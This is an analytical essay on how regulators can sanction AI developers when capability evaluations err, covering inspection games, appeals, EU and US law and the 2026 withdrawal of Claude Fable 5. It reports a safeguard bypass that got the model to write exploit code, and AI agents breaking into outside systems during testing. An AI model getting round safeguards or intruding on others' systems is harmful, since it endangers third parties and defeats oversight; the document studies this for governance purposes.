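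| Penalty | Share of models the agency tests | Share of models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | 50% | 20% |
| €400 million | 25% | 20% |
| €1 billion | 10% | 20% |

The last column doesn't change because it depends only on the agency's costs and rewards. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) explains that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. Doubling the value of a catch to the agency would therefore reduce the share of dangerous models to about 10%.

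The earlier formula left out some of the damage that false alarms do. If they did the agency no harm, only 14% of models would be dangerous. An agency that fears embarrassment tests only when violations are common enough to justify the risk, and developers can exploit this. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same two effects in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, for an AI system that audits another during training. A larger penalty reduces auditing, and more harmful false alarms reduce honest behaviour. They add that the two sides will not generally settle at this balance, so the figures in the table are a reference point, not a forecast.

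Laboratory experiments qualify the theory. Rauhut and Junker (2009) report two in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. They explain the results by saying that people do not fully think through how the other side will respond. A larger fine may deter a potential offender who does not work out that inspectors will relax. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) rebuilds the payoffs from empirical studies and finds that severity may affect offending after all.

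AI companies and regulators employ specialists to think about each other's next move, so limited foresight may do less to preserve deterrence than it does in laboratory experiments. On the other hand, an agency that must test every model can't respond to a higher penalty by inspecting less often, and there are few enough leading developers to make testing every model feasible. The agency could still save money by testing each model less thoroughly, so a higher penalty might lead it to use fewer tokens per test.

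Governments also find it hard to tell whether their inspectors are working. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that hires someone to monitor offenders but sees only how many the monitor catches. A low number may mean that few people offend or that the monitor hardly looks. The paper shows that a higher expected punishment can weaken deterrence in this setting, because the authority can't sustain as much monitoring. A government that judged an AI testing agency only by the number of models it flagged would have the same problem.

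### Audits of deleted data

In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply game theory to machine unlearning, in which a company removes the influence of someone's personal data from a trained model. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it badly. In their model of the game, an auditor runs several tests, fines the company if it fails any of them, and counts the fines as income.

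In this model, unlike in the inspection game, a larger fine improves compliance, but the effect soon levels off. In the simulation, most of the improvement came before the fine exceeded about twice the cost of a single test.

Their formula for the auditor's best number of tests also shows that worse compliance can lead to less testing. If a fine is worth 30 tests and a measure of incomplete deletion rises from 0.05 to 0.1 and then 0.2, the best number of tests goes from about 8 to 11 and then down to 9. The chance of catching the company still rises, from 33% to 67% and then 83%, because careless deletion is easier to spot. When deletion requests are numerous and fines are high, an auditor may therefore reasonably test less as requests increase, so a drop in inspections is not by itself a sign of neglect.

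Lin and colleagues also compare secret audits with announced ones. An auditor that announces the number of tests in advance always does better by its own standards, which combine compliance, fine income and costs. But if it cares enough about money, it announces fewer tests, and companies delete data less thoroughly. Announcing tests can commit a regulator to carrying them out, provided it doesn't use the announcement to commit to only a few.

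These results optimistically assume that each test is as powerful as theory allows and that the tests' errors are independent. But many misses in dangerous capability evaluations have a lasting cause that would also affect further tests. The main analysis also ignores false alarms. If each test wrongly flagged 5% of fully compliant companies, a rule that punished any failure would punish about 40% of them over ten independent tests. The researchers calibrated their simulation on a program with 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, so a regulator can't use its numbers to decide how large a fine on an AI developer should be.

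### Disclosing less

A company that finds a problem can keep quiet about it. If disclosing the problem leads to a penalty of €100 million, and a concealed problem has a 20% chance of coming to light, silence is cheaper on average when the penalty for concealment is below €500 million. Lower penalties for companies that report themselves would reduce that threshold.

The European Union may soon provide a real example. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how both companies then voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. The office reportedly judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations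 of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Other developers could conclude that disclosing an incident puts them at a disadvantage, because a rival that had a similar incident and told nobody would face no investigation. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Those details help others prevent the next incident, but they also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor build a case. A company could respond by letting lawyers remove the useful details, or by not searching its records at all.

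There are also good reasons not to give immunity to companies that disclose. Outside organisations had their systems breached, and disclosure doesn't undo that. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the companies could have prevented the failures by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. Immunity would weaken the incentive to follow them. Suppose better isolation of test systems costs €20 million and reduces the chance of a serious incident from 30% to 5%. With a €100 million penalty for an incident, the isolation is worth buying because it reduces the expected penalty by €25 million. If the company can escape the penalty by disclosing, it can save the €20 million and disclose any incident that follows.

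The EU's approach also gives honest companies some protection, because the Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct. A company that took proper care and still had an incident has a defence. Companies could also face questions from the Commission for reasons other than disclosure. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

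So far, the two companies have not obviously become more secretive. In September, OpenAI pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, according to *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (The Business Index newsletter, 2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents, including a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. But the pledge and these disclosures came before the news of the planned investigations, so they can't show how companies will react to the investigations. Pressure from Washington may also lead companies to keep disclosing incidents, since a White House task force said in October that developers must report them immediately.

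The Commission may not have the power to punish the incidents. The AI Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, companies have less to fear from telling the Commission about accidents in testing, but they also have less reason to prevent them and more reason to keep a risky model in the laboratory.

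## Retests, appeals and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A developer that believes its model was wrongly flagged as dangerous can ask for another test, appeal to a higher authority, or negotiate with the officials who acted on the flag. Anthropic negotiated in June 2026, after the US government forced it to withdraw Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model. The two sides never agreed on whether the model had been dangerous.

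### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

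An Anthropic source told Axios that the government rang at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, followed that evening. Anthropic needed an export licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

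Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that the government ran its own tests, and that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had rejected the company's first changes as inadequate.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. In his letter, quoted in *Curbs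 on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post), he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

Each side blames the other for how far the dispute went. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and it refused. A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

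### Whether it was a false alarm

Using the bypass, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Nobody disputes that the bypass worked, so as a safeguard evaluation, Amazon's test flagged the model correctly. The disagreement is about how much uplift the bypass gave an attacker.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models, among them the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. Other security experts wrote to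 the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

Administration officials told Fox Business that the bypass gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic made its argument about other models to them at the time but did not persuade them. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

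Anthropic had an interest in the result of its comparison, but others could check it because most of the models it named were on sale. A more serious limit is that the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a more persistent attacker might have obtained more. A gap in the safeguards also matters more when the model behind them is stronger, and an official told Axios that other models did not worry the government because none surpassed Mythos. To answer that concern, Anthropic would have to show that the bypass could not expose the abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed none of them and that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong", but the government has not published its tests.

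The order may also have had other grounds. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the technology. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a further worry about China. If officials believed that an adversary already had access to Mythos, a retest of Fable 5's safeguards could not have proved them wrong.

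The published evidence suggests that the flag was a false alarm about uplift and that withdrawing both models worldwide was far too strong a response. The unpublished evidence could reverse that judgement. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* also leaves open whether the order reflected a legitimate concern or a disproportionate reaction.

No published standard set out how serious a bypass had to be before the government could act. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) which evidence thresholds he had applied, whether other models met them, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. There was also no appeal procedure designed for disputed test results. The general export rules let a company ask a senior Commerce official to reconsider an action, but the department is then reviewing its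 own decision, and the action normally stays in force during the review.

### A stricter filter and a severity scale

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic concedes that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

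If the flag was a false alarm, programmers are now having requests blocked needlessly. Anthropic has not published how often it blocks requests, so outsiders can't measure the effect. The company may be able to reduce the blocking later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update to the model's separate biology safeguards cut how often the system switched to a weaker model by about 85%.

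Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Evaluators would score each bypass on four criteria. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Microsoft, Google and other partners, including Amazon, whose report set off the dispute.

| Criterion | What evaluators ask | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It speeds up even experts |
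| Breadth | On how many kinds of target or task does it work? | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It is already public |

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. In the draft, Anthropic lets evaluators raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but never lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass stays at level 0.

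By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would be at level 0, because weaker models could do the same things it unlocked. An official who suspected that it could unlock more would give it a higher score for capability gain. The two sides could have used the scale to see where they disagreed, but they would still have needed a shared method of testing to settle the argument.

The right level can also change while a dispute continues. Anthropic gives the example of a bypass that lets a model discover Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The bypass would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the same bypass would be at level 0 today. A retest can therefore clear a model that evaluators had flagged correctly. Reviewers should judge an appeal against a fine by the tools available when the model was flagged,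 and an appeal against a continuing restriction by the tools available now.

### What a second test does to the errors

Suppose a regulator penalises a developer only if two independent tests both flag its model, and each has the error rates of the fairly good test (α = 0.1, β = 0.3). The probability that both tests flag a safe model is 0.1 × 0.1, so α falls to 0.01. But the probability that both flag a dangerous model is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so β rises to 0.51. The difference in penalty probability between dangerous and safe models, 1 − α − β, drops from 0.60 to 0.48.

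If safety costs a developer €60 million, the minimum penalty that makes that spending worthwhile rises from €100 million to €125 million. A safe developer still benefits, because its expected penalty falls from €10 million to €1.25 million. But the public faces more danger, because evaluators clear about half of the dangerous models they test instead of 30%.

Developers request a retest only when the first result goes against them, so this rule raises β. A regulator could also retest the models that the first test cleared, and run a third test when the first two disagree. If the tests' errors are independent, the majority verdict has an α of 2.8% and a β of 21.6%, both lower than with a single test. Every model would then need at least two tests, so the regulator would have to pay for many more.

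| Rule | α | β | 1 − α − β | Lowest penalty that makes safety pay | Safe developer's expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 30% | 0.60 | €100 million | €10 million |
| Two flags needed, independent errors | 1% | 51% | 0.48 | €125 million | €1.25 million |
| Two flags needed, partly shared errors | 6% | 39% | 0.55 | €109 million | €6.7 million |
| Two flags needed, identical errors | 10% | 30% | 0.60 | €100 million | €10 million |
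| Majority of three, independent errors | 2.8% | 21.6% | 0.76 | €79 million | €2.2 million |

The third row assumes that both tests share flaws. Suppose that 6% of safe models always trigger a false alarm because both tests give too much credit for textbook knowledge, and that each test flags 4.3% of the other safe models by chance, so the total for one test is still 10%. A retest removes nearly all the chance errors but none of the others, so α falls only to about 6%. If both tests also miss the same 20% of dangerous models because of a gap in the questions, as in the earlier example, β rises to 39% instead of 51%.

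A retest is likely to share the first test's flaws when the same agency repeats its own test or a second evaluator borrows the first one's tasks. The retest then seems to confirm the first result but adds little information. In the extreme case, it always gives the same result as the first test, so a developer that pays for an appeal cannot win it.

Two tests can also agree because both measure the wrong thing. In the Fable case, other laboratories that tried Amazon's technique would have correctly found that it worked, but their results would not have shown whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was more useful than another repetition because it tested this disputed point. A developer contesting a flag should therefore be able to propose a different kind of test.

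### Why only some developers should appeal

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) explains how a legal system can correct mistakes without hearing every case twice. The parties often know whether the first decision was wrong. If appealing costs something, and appeal courts tend to reverse wrong decisions more often than right ones, parties wronged by the first decision will appeal and the others will accept the result. The state can adjust the cost with fees or subsidies so that only the wronged parties appeal.

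Suppose an appeal panel reverses 80% of false alarms and 10% of correct flags. The penalty is €100 million, and a developer must deposit €20 million to appeal, refunded only if it wins. The developer of a safe model expects to lose €24 million by appealing (a 20% chance of losing €120 million), so it appeals. The developer of a dangerous model expects to lose €108 million by appealing, so it pays the €100 million penalty.

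The appeals reduce α from 10% to 2% and leave β at 30%, because no dangerous developer uses them. The two-flag rule lowered α slightly more but missed half of the dangerous models. The panel also has few cases to review. If 5 of 100 models are dangerous, the first test wrongly flags 9.5 safe ones on average. At €5 million per thorough review, reviewing those would cost €47.5 million, compared with €500 million for reviewing all 100 models at the start.

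The theory depends on what developers know, and a developer may be unsure whether its model is dangerous. With these numbers, a developer would appeal unless it were more than about 90% certain that the flag was correct. A deposit of €100 million would discourage any developer that thought its model was less than 57% likely to be safe, but few start-ups could raise that much. If the panel relied on the same flawed test as the first evaluator, it would reverse correct and mistaken flags at similar rates, and appeals would no longer separate developers with safe models from those with dangerous ones.

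Appeals also don't correct misses, because no developer appeals a mistaken clearance. In a later article, *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell argues that the threat of reversal makes judges decide more carefully. But if only flags can be reversed, an evaluator can avoid embarrassment more easily by clearing doubtful models than by deciding carefully. A regulator could counter this by letting outsiders challenge clearances. The EU's AI Act partly does this by allowing a panel of independent scientists to alert the AI Office to a model they suspect of posing a serious risk.

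### What waiting costs

If the model stays off the market during an appeal, a safe developer loses sales that it can't recover by winning. Suppose the €100 million penalty consists of €90 million in lost sales during the appeal and a €10 million fine at the end. Requiring a second independent flag before the fine then reduces a safe developer's expected loss only from €10 million to €9.1 million, because the first flag alone stops the sales.

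The withdrawal also hurt customers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, told a court that losing access was making its business less viable.

If the model stays on sale, however, a developer can profit from a hopeless appeal while the public carries the risk. A dangerous model that earns €1 billion a year brings in about €83 million for every month that the appeal delays its withdrawal, far more than the €20 million deposit.

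To choose between the two, a regulator can compare the expected harm of leaving the model on the market with the value lost by suspending it. In the earlier example of 100 models, a flagged model had a 27% chance of being dangerous. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 10% chance per year of causing a disaster, and that the model is worth €1 billion a year to its developer and users. Suspending it during the appeal is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than about €37 billion. The length of the appeal doesn't change this threshold, because a longer appeal increases the expected harm and the lost value in the same proportion.

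That last step assumes the risk stays constant over time. If a bypass has just become public, attackers will probably try it in the first few days, and a short suspension may prevent most of the harm. If only its discoverers know about it, the developer may have time to fix the safeguards while the model stays on sale. Discoverability, the fourth criterion in Anthropic's scale, therefore matters when deciding whether to suspend a model before anyone has checked the finding.

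Rasser, a former AI executive who works on technology policy, proposes a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order and a written, independently validated finding within 30 days. The burden of proof would stay with the government, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Anthropic's models were back before the written finding would have been due, so the proposal would not necessarily have shortened the suspension. It would have required the government to put its findings in writing, which would have given Anthropic specific claims to contest.

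### Challenging a decision in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lets developers contest the classification of a model as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so falls under this classification, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission when its model meets this condition, but can argue at the same time that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer has the burden of proof, and if it does not convince the Commission, the extra duties for systemic-risk models apply.

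If the Commission added the model to the group on its own initiative, the developer may ask for a reassessment, but only after six months, and only for objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. This helps a developer whose model's risk has changed, for example because open-weight models have caught up with it. It is less useful to a developer that thinks the first decision was wrong, because that objection is not a new reason. Six months is also a long time when developers release several models a year.

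A developer that thinks the Commission's original decision was mistaken can challenge it in the EU's courts, usually within two months. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. A company that obeyed a mistaken demand to withdraw a model could therefore win its case long after its customers had moved to a rival.

Fines get closer scrutiny. Before the Commission fines a provider under Article 101, it must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The chance of an increase makes a weak appeal risky, a little like the deposit in Shavell's theory. The judges would still depend on expert evidence about what a model could do, and if they received only the Commission's original test, they could repeat any error in it.

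### Challenging a decision in the United States

The Constitution forbids the US government to take someone's property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to decide how much process is due by weighing three factors: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the likely benefit of more safeguards, and what those safeguards would cost the government. The second factor makes error rates part of the legal argument. If a second test lowers the false alarm rate α from 10% to 1% and a false alarm costs €100 million, the test saves the developer of a safe model €9 million on average, which a judge could weigh against the test's cost and delay.

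Courts accept less process in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city officials seize and destroy rotten food before any hearing, since the owner could sue afterwards. The government could defend a sudden suspension of an AI model in the same way, but the argument gets weaker the longer the suspension continues without a hearing.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the due process concerns about a licensing system for AI models negligible, but advise regulators to define what developers are entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company whose model is already on sale has more to lose than one still waiting for permission, and therefore has a stronger claim to a hearing. This is one reason it matters whether the government had approved Fable 5 before its release. They also expect that agencies would need a new law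 from Congress to run such a system, and the June order was not based on such a law.

Lawyers have focused on whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. The order was a private letter telling one company that it needed a licence, a tool the department had previously used for sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown points to three earlier opinions in which the department's export bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the legal backing appears "novel and uncertain". A successful challenge on these grounds would have removed the order without anyone deciding whether the model was dangerous.

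No court reached either question. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Something similar happened in 2007, when the State Department ended its policy of refusing a company's applications to export defence goods. The D.C. Circuit (2007) then dismissed the company's appeal as moot, since there was nothing left to decide, and cancelled the lower court's judgment. When officials lift an order before a judge rules on it, other developers get no ruling on what the law allows.

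A judge can sometimes act in time. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, a label that would have barred government contractors from doing business with the company. A court suspended the sanctions while the case continued. The digital-rights group EFF said the sanctions would otherwise have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. But that case was about the government's treatment of a company, and judges may hesitate longer before restoring a model that officials describe as a weapon.

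### How banks contest a stress test

The Federal Reserve has run a similar system for years. It calculates how much money each large US bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result helps to set how much capital the bank must hold. Like an AI evaluation, this stress test is meant to predict harm, and a mistake in either direction is expensive. For a bank with $700 billion in risk-weighted assets, an error of 0.2 percentage points in the requirement amounts to $1.4 billion of capital.

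A bank that disagrees has 15 days to ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider, and the Federal Reserve aims to answer within 30. In 2020 five banks asked, and the Federal Reserve turned them all down. In 2024 Goldman Sachs persuaded it to change how it had treated certain past expenses, which lowered the bank's buffer from 6.4% to 6.2%. A year later Morgan Stanley got its buffer reduced from 5.1% to 4.3%. These successes show that a regulator can admit a specific mistake without abandoning the test, but they don't show how many errors remain uncorrected, because the Federal Reserve both runs the test and decides the appeals.

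The Federal Reserve normally publishes the results in late June and applies the new requirement from 1 October, so it can finish its review before the bank has to comply. Evaluators could do the same for unreleased models by delivering results early enough for a retest before the planned launch. For a model already in public use, waiting three months could be dangerous. A bank's requirement can also change by a fraction of a percentage point, whereas Lutnick's order in effect switched a model off.

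Banks complained for years that they could not check the Federal Reserve's stress-test models, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish them for comment. AI evaluators would find it harder to publish their questions, because a developer that has seen them can train its next model to fail them. Evaluators could instead show a developer the full record of its own model's test and then retire those questions, but they would have to write new ones after each appeal.

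## Designing sanctions around unreliable evaluations

The Federal Reserve can delay an increase in a bank's capital buffer by three months, so it can let the bank contest its stress test. Lawmakers who design sanctions for AI developers can also choose what to punish and when. They can penalise something easier to observe than danger, make a sanction temporary, match it to the strength of the evidence, or wait until a model causes harm. These choices determine how much harm a wrong test result does and who suffers it.

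| Design | What triggers it | How α and β enter | Who bears the cost of a mistake | How developers can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for not testing or for false reports | A missing test or a dishonest report | Not directly | The public, if an honest test misses a danger | Test weakly and report it honestly |
| Temporary restriction | A preliminary finding of danger | A false alarm costs weeks of sales; a miss triggers nothing | Safe developers and their users | Stall until the order lapses |
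| Penalty scaled to the evidence | The score itself | Errors lead to small penalties as well as large ones | More safe developers, most of them less heavily | Shave points off the score |
| Lower penalty for self-reporting | The developer's own report | Through the developer's own tests | Victims, if the discount is too large | Avoid looking for problems |
| Liability protection after a clear result | A clear result | β is the share of dangerous models that get protection | Victims | Find a lenient evaluator |
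| Liability after harm | Actual harm | Not directly, but courts make errors too | Victims, if the developer can't pay | Keep few assets in the liable company |
| Public spending on better tests | Nothing | Both fall | Taxpayers | Train on leaked questions |

### Penalties for not testing and for false reports

Officials can much more reliably tell whether a developer ran a test than whether its model is dangerous. In an earlier example, a thorough test cost a developer €20 million on average, including the safeguards it might have to add, while not testing cost €6 million. If the developer were certain to be fined just over €14 million for not testing, testing would be cheaper, and a regulator could set that fine without knowing α or β.

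The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, relies partly on such penalties. A developer that fails to publish its safety framework or report its test results could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so the maximum fine would reach $14 million in about two weeks. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes penalties that scale with worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Scaling penalties with revenue would matter more to a very large company, which could afford fixed fines of $365 million a year if the model it was hiding earned billions.

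These penalties do little to discourage weak tests. The FRONTIER Act punishes inaccurate statements only if the developer makes them knowingly, and it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

Regulators can address part of the problem by prescribing how much effort developers put into testing. If the rules require 50 million tokens per attempt, an auditor can tell from the logs that a developer that stopped at 10 million broke them. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write minimum requirements for outside assessments, which could include a token budget. Any fixed number would need frequent revision, though, because models can use increasingly large budgets and developers may do only the minimum.

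### Restrictions that lapse unless the evidence grows

A penalty for false reports can't stop a developer from releasing a model that it has honestly reported as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act therefore also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after a preliminary determination that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

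Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the risk. Anthropic had no such information when it lost Claude Fable 5. The Secretary can also limit an order to certain users or uses, so a false alarm about hacking need not stop hospitals from using a model.

For a model worth €1 billion a year, a mistaken provisional order costs about €123 million, and a mistaken final order can add as much as €247 million. The benefit of the time limit depends on what evaluators learn before it expires. In an earlier example with 100 models, the fairly good test flagged an average of 9.5 safe models and 3.5 dangerous ones. If each model is worth €1 billion a year, suspending the flagged models for a year costs €9.5 billion for the safe ones alone.

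Now suppose evaluators suspend the flagged models for 45 days and run a second, better test, which clears 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the dangerous ones. The loss from sanctioning safe models falls to about €2 billion, and an average of 0.35 dangerous models return to the market. If evaluators instead repeat the first test with the same flaws, they learn nothing from the extra 45 days.

A developer could exploit the deadline by delaying evaluators' access, since the Secretary may not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The bill also gives a safe developer little outside help at first. The developer can request a hearing, where the Secretary has the burden of proof and must hand over the information behind the order, but the Secretary may choose the officer who runs it. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims.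 A department that made an honest mistake would probably correct it within the 45 days, but one that acted for political reasons might not.

### Penalties that grow with the evidence

A regulator can also raise the penalty as the evidence of danger gets stronger, instead of using a single threshold. In the earlier test-score example, safe models average 40 and dangerous ones average 60. With a single threshold, a penalty of €88 million for any score of at least 50 makes €60 million of safety work worthwhile, and it costs the developer of a safe model €14 million on average.

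Suppose the regulator instead charges half the penalty for scores from 45 to 55 and the full penalty above 55. The full penalty would then have to be €96 million to deter equally well. A safe developer's expected loss would rise to €18 million, because scores between 45 and 50 are more common among safe models than among dangerous ones.

The graded penalty can still be better for a small company. A start-up with €90 million in assets has a 16% chance of losing nearly everything under the single penalty. Under the graded one, it has a 7% chance of ruin and a 24% chance of losing €48 million. The graded penalty also weakens the incentive to trim a score just enough to get under a threshold. Lowering a score from 51 to 49 saves €88 million under the single penalty and nothing under the graded one. The graded penalty still rewards trimming around its steps at 45 and 55, which a smooth scale would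 not have.

### When a rule can sort good providers from bad

Singh and colleagues ask when such a scheme can get every provider that meets a requirement to enter the market and keep out every provider that doesn't. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers licences whose value depends on test results, so a company in effect bets the fee on how its model will test.

Under the condition described earlier, no random mixture of rule-breaking models may meet the rule, and a model exactly on the boundary must count as breaking it. The results that break the rule therefore form what statisticians call a credal set.

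The earlier example of mixing shows why the condition matters. Model A helped with 30% of harmful biology requests and no hacking requests, model B did the reverse, and the limit was 20% for each kind. An honest model C, added to this example, would help with 15% of each kind of request and meet both limits.

Suppose entry costs €50 million and the evaluator sends one request, equally likely to be about biology or hacking. The licence is worth €60 million if the model refuses and nothing if it helps. All three models have a 15% chance of helping, so each company expects to earn €51 million, and A and B enter along with C. If the regulator lowers the licence's value to €58 million, each company expects €49.3 million and all three stay out.

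The regulator could try to treat the two dangers differently by keeping the €58 million licence and paying €10 million when the model helps with biology. The company with C then expects €50.05 million and enters, but the company with A expects €50.8 million and enters too. No other set of payments would let in only the company with C, because C's expected earnings are always halfway between A's and B's, so if C's company can make a profit, at least one of the others can as well.

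A longer test doesn't solve the problem of mixing, because a company that sends each request to A or B at random produces the same results as C. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could discover the mixing, which is a reason to give evaluators more than the ability to send requests.

A checklist of separate requirements often fails the condition even when each requirement satisfies it. If two models both help with more than 20% of biology requests, so does any mixture of them, and the same is true of two models that both break the hacking limit. But if one model breaks only the biology limit and the other breaks only the hacking limit, as A and B do, a mixture of them can meet both limits.

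Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around this. A regulator can prohibit every mixture of prohibited models, or it can replace the checklist with a weighted average. In the example, if the two kinds of request count equally, both lead to the same rule: a model must help with less than 10% of all harmful requests. No mixture of models that break this rule can meet it, because an average of rates above 10% is also above 10%. But C, which met both original limits, now breaks the rule. An average also works better when the dangers are similarly severe than when one could kill millions.

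In the first experiment, each of three prohibited models produced three possible results with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, in a different order for each model. A provider chose among the models at random, which made every result equally likely. A regulator that compared the provider with each prohibited model individually granted it a licence. A regulator that also prohibited mixtures of those models did not grant a licence, and the provider did not participate.

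The second experiment used photographs of birds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary model learned to rely on the background. A second model was trained to do well on the rarer combinations. The entry fee was 15 and a licence could be worth at most 250. After 300 calibration images, the second model's licence grew to the maximum, while the ordinary model's never covered the fee. Nearly all of the difference came from hard images, such as waterbirds on land. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could similarly learn more from a few tasks on which safe and dangerous models differ than from many that both can do.

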